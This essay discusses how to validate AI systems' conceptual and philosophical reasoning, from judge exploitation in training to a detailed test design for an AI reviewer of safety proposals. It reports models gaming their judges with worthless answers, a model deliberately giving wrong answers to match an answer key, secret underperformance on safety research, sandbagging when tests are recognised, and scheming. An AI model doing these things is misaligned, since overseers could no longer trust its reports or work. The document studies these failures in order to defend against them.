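An error rate that hardly matters in a test can ruin training. The trained judge gave none of the 100 bad critiques a rating of 0.9 or more, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such undeserved ratings could be as high as 3%. That would barely affect a model's average score in a test. In training, however, a model writes many thousands of critiques and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the undeserved ratings share a cause, the model may learn to include it in every critique.

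In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary user requests. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ideal judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Then they trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

Every model trained on a judge that scored without reasoning learned to exploit it. The training judge's scores rose, usually to the maximum, while the strong judge's scores for the same answers eventually fell. Using a larger training judge only delayed this. The largest agreed closely with the strong judge on a fixed set of answers, with an alpha of 0.88. Giving it a rubric for each request raised alpha to 0.90 but didn't stop the exploitation.

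Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to work better, because the strong judge's scores rose as well. But when the researchers read the answers of one model trained this way, they found it had learned to write worthless answers that fooled both judges. On a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, the same model beat a stronger system about 90% of the time in creative writing. Warning the strong judge about the trick in its instructions didn't help.

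Agreement with experts on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to use in training. The problem would also be harder to notice in philosophy. The researchers could tell from reading the answers that they were worthless, but a bad argument that impresses a good grader may impress a human reader too.

### A ladder of graders

People can catch a grader's mistakes only while they can still judge the work themselves. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, considers how grading could continue once people can no longer do this. The essay gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

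Under one proposal, human philosophers grade AI systems, and developers use the grades to make the systems somewhat better at philosophy than people are. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. At each step, the graders assess how well a system reasons, regardless of whether they agree with its conclusions.

The ladder depends on the assumption that graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. The essay's example is Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whose work many people can recognise as excellent without being able to match it. A commenter on Forethought's site asked why we should think this is true in general. Parfit's readers have had decades of replies from other philosophers to help them judge his work, but a grader of new work would have none.

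The evidence from AI systems is discouraging so far. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as people did. *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that can produce correct answers may still be unable to tell valid reasoning from plausible errors.

A more serious objection is that nothing outside the ladder corrects its errors. Each generation trains on the previous generation's grades, the same setup in which models learned to exploit their judges. If the first generation of graders overrates technical vocabulary, for example, the second may learn to treat it as part of good philosophy and reward it more heavily in the third.

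Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several different systems and trusting them where they agree. As with panels of human graders, this wouldn't expose a mistake that all the systems shared. The essay also concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, so the ladder might never lead to agreement. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants answers than for a test that only measures skill.

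### Shulman's plan

The essay's other main proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build AI systems that reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple principles. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to whichever did best. This way, nobody would need to be able to recognise good philosophy.

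In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman describes a version that compares rules of reasoning. A rule might be to decide how to analyse data before seeing it, or to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side. The rules should be few and simple, because a long enough list could contain the answers. Developers would also train a system to deceive people while following the rules, to see whether any lies got through.

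Shulman's best evidence that such rules matter comes from science. Only about half of the findings published in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. The share is much higher for studies that a journal agreed to publish before anyone knew the results.

The plan assumes that the methods that work best on checkable questions also work best in philosophy. But suppose two systems reason identically about physics and forecasting and differ only in ethics. One rejects a moral principle if it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case like Push, while the other keeps the principle and rejects the intuition. They will get the same scores on checkable questions but may disagree about utilitarianism, so the test can't show which one to trust.

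Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but hopes that very capable systems would lack some human biases, such as our failure to grasp large numbers. Participants in the comments discussed adding philosophical questions whose answers people already feel sure of. A commenter replied that this avoids the question of how to decide which answers are right. Deciding this would again require expert judgment, which the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

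Shulman also proposes testing the rules on harder questions, such as whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. These questions are closer to philosophy because the available evidence doesn't settle them. However, there are few independent historical questions of this kind. For example, Shulman points out that a system that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

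### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Debate is a way to help a judge assess work that would be too difficult to assess unaided. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise flaws that the debaters point out, not find them. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

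Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could distort the result of a debate. They asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The side with the trick argued for the wrong answer as often as for the right one. The tricks raised the share of readers that side convinced by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

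The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick is probably less effective than the ones in the study. But a debater trained to win would also learn to keep the tricks that work. The study doesn't show what happens when both sides use tricks, though the effects might partly cancel out.

A larger group of AI debaters may not be any better. Wang, Li and colleagues found that when several models debate, they tend to converge on the majority's answer, which hides how well any of them can judge.

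Even a judge immune to rhetoric can face an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which seems 99% certain when read alone. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). An honest opponent can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't show where. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge will get some arguments wrong whether they accept this complaint or ignore it.

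Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as important in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included clarity in the LMCA rubric partly because of it. A clarity score helps with vague writing, but a long argument can contain a wrong step even when every step is clear. The rubric also gives a critique no credit for merely complaining that a position fails to justify its claims, so the honest opponent would score close to zero.

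Shulman suggests that a weaker model could cross-examine a stronger one, since checking a chain of reasoning is often easier than finding one. This works well if the questions lead to a claim that the weaker model can check independently, such as a calculation. In philosophy, they may instead lead to a claim such as "unfelt pain is possible", which can be as hard to settle as the original question.

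## What a valid evaluation of AI conceptual work needs

Suppose an AI safety laboratory receives 200 research proposals a year that rely mainly on argument, including threat models (accounts of how a system could cause harm), schemes for supervising advanced systems, and outlines of safety cases. An AI system reviews each proposal, and an expert checks every review before the laboratory acts on it. The laboratory wants to know whether it can stop these checks. A high LMCA score wouldn't be enough to decide this, because judging a short critique is a different task from finding what is wrong with a ten-page proposal.

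### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, has developed an approach to validity since the early 1990s that suits this kind of question. The evaluator states the claim the score has to support, lists the inferences that lead from the score to the claim, and collects evidence for each one, putting most effort into the doubtful ones. A score that is valid for one use therefore needs new evidence for another. Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers are planning AI-human hybrid to prevent rogue models*, wants AI evaluations to be as specific as drug tests, which examine a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient.

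The laboratory's claim might be that the AI reviewer, working alone, finds serious flaws in proposals of up to ten pages nearly as often as the present procedure does, raises no more false alarms, and will keep doing so when nobody checks. A serious flaw is one that would make the laboratory reject or redesign the project. Four inferences, which follow Kane's scheme, connect a test score with this claim:

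- scoring: the marks a review gets reflect how good the review is
- generalisation: the system would get a similar score with other proposals and other markers of the same kind
- extrapolation: the system does as well in real reviews as on the test
- decision: at that level of performance, dropping the expert's check does more good than harm

The argument fails if any of the four fails, however strong the others are.

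In *TASTE*, the nearest published test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals with strongly confident scores. For the 92 remaining pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

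With 92 pairs, a 60% score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/92)) and a margin of error of about 10. Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers but may have been barely better than a coin toss. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also concerns empirical proposals, which later experiments can check, and the confidence filter removes the cases where an expert's help would matter most. The test therefore gives the laboratory a reason for caution but doesn't measure how well the system reviews conceptual work.

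*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. To separate this from programming ability, Sherburn had the tested model direct a fixed coding agent, which ran all the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. This result doesn't transfer to the laboratory's case either, because experimental results exposed the model's mistakes.

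The table below shows which parts of a suitable design come from published work. Steps marked "proposal" are suggestions for this case, not established practice.

| Step | Main inference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tasks from the real work | Extrapolation | Proposal, based on the results of Kilov and colleagues |
| Use unpublished items | Extrapolation | Sherburn |
| Plant known flaws | Scoring | Proposal |
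| Hide authors and use one style | Scoring | Cooper and colleagues (hiding authors); proposal (one style) |
| Recruit raters from opposed schools | Generalisation | Proposal |
| Swap conclusions | Scoring | Proposal |
| Test specialists under the same conditions | Decision | Sherburn |
| Compare with general ability and persuasiveness | Scoring | Bean and colleagues (knowledge); proposal (persuasiveness) |
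| Look for later confirmation | Extrapolation | Carlsmith |
| Test the system when it expects no test | Extrapolation | Proposal |

### Choosing the proposals

The evaluator should draw proposals at random from those the laboratory has received, keeping the same mix of subjects and lengths. Otherwise the test may consist of tidy examples that make the system look better than it is. Several of the models Kilov and colleagues tested, for example, did worse than people once irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. To detect this problem, the evaluator can give the system summaries of some proposals and the full text of others. If the system finds far more flaws in the summaries, a test built on summaries would have overstated its skill. For training data, Carlsmith similarly prefers examples of people extending a concept to a new case during practical work over the theoretical arguments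 of most academic papers.

The proposals should also be unpublished, because a system may remember objections that people have raised to published ones. Sherburn keeps the tasks in TasteVal private for this reason. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests a check for memory when the evaluator has to use published material. The evaluator gives the model only a paper's title and authors and asks it to recall as many details as it can, then asks the same of an older model trained before the paper existed. The older model's correct guesses show how much a model can infer without having seen the paper. If the newer model does much better, and also writes better reviews of the papers it recalls, memory explains part of its score.

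### Planting known flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real proposal, so the evaluator can't calculate what share of them a review found. Planting flaws partly solves this. Once experts have accepted a proposal's reasoning, the evaluator changes one detail so that an argument no longer works.

For example, a proposal might rely on two monitoring systems, each of which misses one dangerous action in 100. Its stated conclusion is that both will miss the same action only once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). In the intact version, two companies built the monitors from different data. In the altered version, the second monitor is a lightly retrained copy of the first, so the two may miss the same actions. In the worst case, both would fail together once in 100 times, which is 100 times as often as the proposal's estimate. Only the conclusion of the altered version is false, so a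 reviewer has to notice that the calculation depends on independence and that a copy isn't independent of the original.

Each reviewer sees only one version of a proposal, and the evaluator compares the results. Suppose the AI reviewer objects to the calculation in 45 of 60 altered proposals and 18 of 60 intact ones. It then detects 75% of the planted flaws and raises false alarms on 30% of the intact proposals. A system that complained about independence in every review would find all 60 planted flaws but would also raise 60 false alarms, which would show that it wasn't distinguishing flawed proposals from intact ones.

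The planted flaws should vary in kind. Some could be words that change meaning between page 2 and page 7, and others could be conclusions about all AI systems when the argument supports them only for some. Careless editing can give a flaw away, so the evaluator should show a separate model both versions of a text and ask only which one was altered. If the model does much better than chance when it sees only the few sentences around the change, those sentences probably need rewriting. Planted flaws cover only mistakes the evaluator could think of, so the test also needs real proposals, with experts marking the reviews.

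### Marking the reviews

Specialists and the AI system should review the same proposals, and a panel should mark all the reviews without knowing who wrote which. Because LMCA's raters could often recognise a machine's prose, an editor should also put every review into the same plain style and length, and a second person should confirm that the editor didn't drop or improve any objections. After marking, the evaluator asks the panel to guess which reviews came from AI. If half of them did and the panel guesses right much more than half the time, the panel could tell the reviews apart, and opinions about AI may have influenced the marks.

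The panel should include people who disagree about the subject. In AI safety, one important disagreement is about whether present training methods will produce scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards others. The laboratory could recruit four researchers who expect scheming and four who doubt it. The average of eight raters' scores is also much more reliable than one rater's score.

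If one group prefers the AI's reviews and the other prefers the specialists', the panel's average can hide the split, so the laboratory should require the AI reviewer to meet the standard in each group separately. The panel can discuss its disagreements, as in TASTE, but the evaluator should keep the marks given before discussion and any cases that remain disputed.

Graders may also reward reviews and proposals that agree with them. To test for this, the evaluator writes pairs of arguments with the same structure and opposite conclusions:

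> Every training method so far has left some deceptive behaviour in the model, so the next one will too.
>
> Every training method so far has removed some deceptive behaviour from the model, so the next one will too.

Both arguments draw a conclusion about a new method from past methods without giving any reason to think the new one is similar. A reviewer who raises this objection to only one of them may be reacting to its conclusion. That can be reasonable, because people need less evidence for a claim they already have good reason to believe. Graders should therefore mark how much support the premises give, not how plausible the conclusion is. Both groups on the panel will tend to prefer a version that is better written, so if each group instead prefers the version it agrees with, the marks reflect agreement.

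The AI reviewer needs the same test, but in some runs the instructions should also mention that the laboratory's director believes one of the conclusions. If the reviewer then criticizes that conclusion less harshly, it is responding to its reader. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that during training, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes deliberately gave published answers it knew were wrong because it suspected the answer key would reward them. A system that can guess what a panel believes could similarly write reviews to match.

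### Comparing the system with specialists

If an AI reviewer finds 75% of the flaws planted in a set of proposals, that score means little until the laboratory knows what share its own specialists find. The specialists should have the same proposals, time limit, search tools and instructions as the AI. Without this comparison, an evaluator may set the pass mark too high for any person to reach, or so low that any competent student could pass.

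The right people to compare an AI system with depend on the decision the evaluation will inform. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and set a demanding standard by using the best attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in a model. AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 found better methods than the researchers did. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so that they wouldn't have to rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether a method worked. The laboratory has no such benchmark for a threat model.

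An evaluation of an AI reviewer should include a comparison with the current procedure, in which an expert corrects the AI's review. The AI could outperform the average specialist and still make mistakes that an expert would catch in a quick check.

### How many items are enough

Part of the test could follow LMCA, with the system rating critiques of the proposals and the evaluator correlating its ratings with the panel's. For a correlation r measured on n independent items, the standard error is approximately

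standard error = (1 − r²)/√n

With r = 0.7, the numerator is 0.51, so the standard error is about 0.036 for 200 items (0.51/14.1) and about 0.016 for 1,000 items (0.51/31.6). The margins of error are roughly twice that, 0.07 and 0.03. A 200-item test therefore can't show that a system scoring 0.70 is better than one scoring 0.66, unless the two systems make very similar errors on the same items.

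The formula assumes that items are independent, but critiques of the same proposal are not. A system that misunderstands a proposal will probably misjudge several critiques of it. A common correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of critiques per proposal and ρ is how strongly the results within a proposal resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3 and the 200 critiques come from only 20 proposals, the correction is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 critiques are then worth about 54 independent ones, and the standard error nearly doubles, to 0.069. LMCA's 1,461 critiques of 560 positions average 2.6 per position, so with the same ρ they would be worth about 985.

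This correction was designed for averages and is only a rough guide for correlations. The bootstrap, which recalculates the score on thousands of random resamples of the data, is better. Dhoot and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for their LMCA scores. Evaluators should resample whole proposals with all their critiques, because resampling single critiques would treat them as independent and make the margin of error too small. Since critiques of the same proposal are not independent, money is usually better spent on new proposals than on more critiques of old ones.

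Testing for rare but serious mistakes requires a separate sample-size calculation. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of the most dangerous flaws, the evaluator would need to plant about 300 of them and have the system catch every one (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Few laboratories will prepare that many, so most will have to accept a weaker guarantee or have the expert review proposals where a mistake could be disastrous.

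### Ruling out ability and persuasion

Reviewing scores may reflect only general ability. They could still be useful to the laboratory, since a system could be a good reviewer because it is good at most things. But if the reviewing test adds no information beyond a general benchmark, the laboratory could save money by looking up the benchmark score instead.

To find out, the evaluator can test several dozen models and see whether their reviewing scores predict success at real reviews once general ability is taken out. The partial correlation does this:

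partial correlation = (r(test, real) − r(test, general) × r(real, general)) / √((1 − r(test, general)²)(1 − r(real, general)²))

Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.60 with real reviews and 0.80 with general ability, and that real reviews correlate at 0.70 with general ability. Controlling for general ability, the partial correlation between test scores and real reviews is (0.60 − 0.56)/0.43, or about 0.09, so the test adds almost nothing to a measure of general ability. If test scores correlated with real reviews at 0.80 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and the test would clearly be worth having.

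Evaluators can also examine individual questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of each question from the pattern of answers. Across 192 language models, three factors explained most of the differences in scores on eight safety benchmarks, which means that many of the benchmarks were measuring the same things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) audits benchmarks to see which capabilities each question measures. Such an audit of the laboratory's test might show that some questions depend mostly on knowing the literature.

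The evaluator can also use the planted flaws to test whether persuasive reviews are more likely to be right. The evaluator gives non-specialist readers some reviews that correctly identify a planted flaw and others that allege the same flaw in an intact proposal. If both kinds convince the readers equally often, a review's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is right. If the panel also gives both kinds similar marks, the laboratory can't use those marks to measure conceptual skill.

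### Waiting for later confirmation

A panel and an AI reviewer can share a blind spot even if the panel is divided on other matters. Later events sometimes reveal these blind spots, so the evaluator collects proposals written before the system's training cutoff whose authors, or researchers on both sides, acknowledged a serious error only after that date. The system reviews each original proposal, and the evaluator counts how often it raises the error. Each review should be limited to about three main objections, because a system that listed thirty could include the right one by chance. If the panel gives high marks to reviews that missed errors its own members later acknowledged, its marks are a poor standard.

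Several researchers have tried similar methods for research ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the scientific literature up to a point in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison shows how well a model anticipates a field, but a whole field can follow a fashion, so a model can anticipate it without being right. *TastyBench* judged research choices by how quickly papers gathered citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed.

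A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposed a stricter test. A model whose training ended just after researchers published a defence called DiffPure would suggest how to attack it, and an evaluator would compare the suggestion with the attack that later worked. People from other subfields who didn't know the outcome could take the same test. Conceptual research has few results this clear. The closest equivalent is an author's admission that an argument fails, which is still a judgment, though one against the author's interest.

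### Ability and the disposition to use it

Everything so far measures ability, but the laboratory's claim also depends on whether the system will use that ability when nobody checks its work. N8 Programs mentions an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming on safety research, the kind of work the laboratory wants to hand over.

Language models often recognise tests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models may then perform worse on purpose. Their method can detect simple cases, such as the unusual pattern of answers from a system that solves hard items and fails easy ones. But a system that lowered its performance evenly would look like a weaker system. The opposite problem, that a system might review carefully during a test and carelessly afterwards, matters more to the laboratory.

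The evaluator should therefore mix proposals with planted flaws into the system's ordinary work, in the same format and through the same software, while experts are still checking everything. If the system finds 80% of planted flaws in the announced test but 60% in ordinary work, it isn't using all its ability on ordinary work. The proposals should cover different subjects, including plans to restrict or monitor AI systems. A system that finds flaws equally well in plans about voting rules and plans about its own supervision gives less reason for concern than one whose performance changes with the subject. A difference wouldn't prove a hidden motive, because one subject may be harder. Comparing the system's results with specialists' results on the same proposals would help distinguish these explanations.

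Spot checks should continue after the laboratory drops the general check. If experts secretly check 20 of the year's 200 reviews and one review in five contains a serious lapse, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one lapse (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only one review in a hundred does, the chance falls to 18%. Spot checks can catch a general decline but will probably miss a system that fails rarely and selectively. Carlsmith also suggests using transparency tools to examine how a system reaches its philosophical conclusions, which might reveal selective failures that the finished reviews don't.

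### Making the decision

Suppose the tests show that the AI reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws, and that an expert who checks its reviews catches half of the missed flaws. If 40 of the 200 proposals have a serious flaw, the AI misses 8 and the expert catches 4. At two hours per check, the laboratory spends 400 hours a year to catch 4 flaws, or 100 hours per flaw.

Spending 100 hours this way is worthwhile if a flawed proposal would waste three researchers' time for six months, but the check adds little if experts will re-examine every promising idea before anyone spends money on it. The same scores could therefore be good enough to justify unchecked reviews of early ideas but not of safety cases. A new version of the system would need new tests, at least with planted flaws and of its behaviour in the ordinary stream, because its ability and disposition may both differ from the old version's.

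### The dispute over speeding up conceptual reasoning

A test that can support this decision would also help developers train AI systems to reason better about conceptual questions. In November 2026, writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disagreed about whether that would be good.

In favour of training models on conceptual work, Cooper and colleagues argue that safety may depend on how early AI can do risk-reducing work relative to when it acquires dangerous abilities, so selectively improving the useful skills could help. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that companies already use benchmarks to automate research on making AI more capable, and argues that safety research will fall behind unless it has its own. But frmsaul's examples are mostly tasks with easily checked numerical results, and the post leaves building threat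 models to people, at least for now. The argument therefore supports measuring safety research in general more strongly than it supports training models on conceptual work.

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, replies that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current systems safe. On this view, present models are already somewhat misaligned, but they don't reason well enough about their situation and aims to turn that into a coherent scheme. Better conceptual reasoning would remove the obstacle. It would also cut short the period in which people can safely get useful work out of AI on narrower tasks. The essay that williawa criticises accepts that scheming is a more serious cost than faster AI progress in general, but expects the gain for safety to be larger.

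The disagreement is therefore about whether models fail to scheme because they reason badly. N8 Programs describes several recent models that showed parts of the reasoning needed for scheming without combining them into a plan, which fits williawa's account. However, models with no settled aim to scheme for would behave the same way, and improving their reasoning would be less dangerous. Researchers could test whether bad reasoning is the cause by improving a small model's conceptual reasoning and measuring whether it then pursued hidden aims more consistently.

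It is also unclear how much difference special training would make. A contributor to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that fairly ordinary work on capabilities can also make models better at conceptual alignment research. If so, both the benefits and the danger that williawa describes would arise without special training, and laboratories would need a way to notice them.

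That gives even someone who accepts williawa's argument a good reason to build the test. The design already requires keeping the proposals and marks private, which would stop developers from training on them directly. But a developer who sees the scores could still choose whichever training method raises them, so the evaluator also has to decide who sees the scores and how often.
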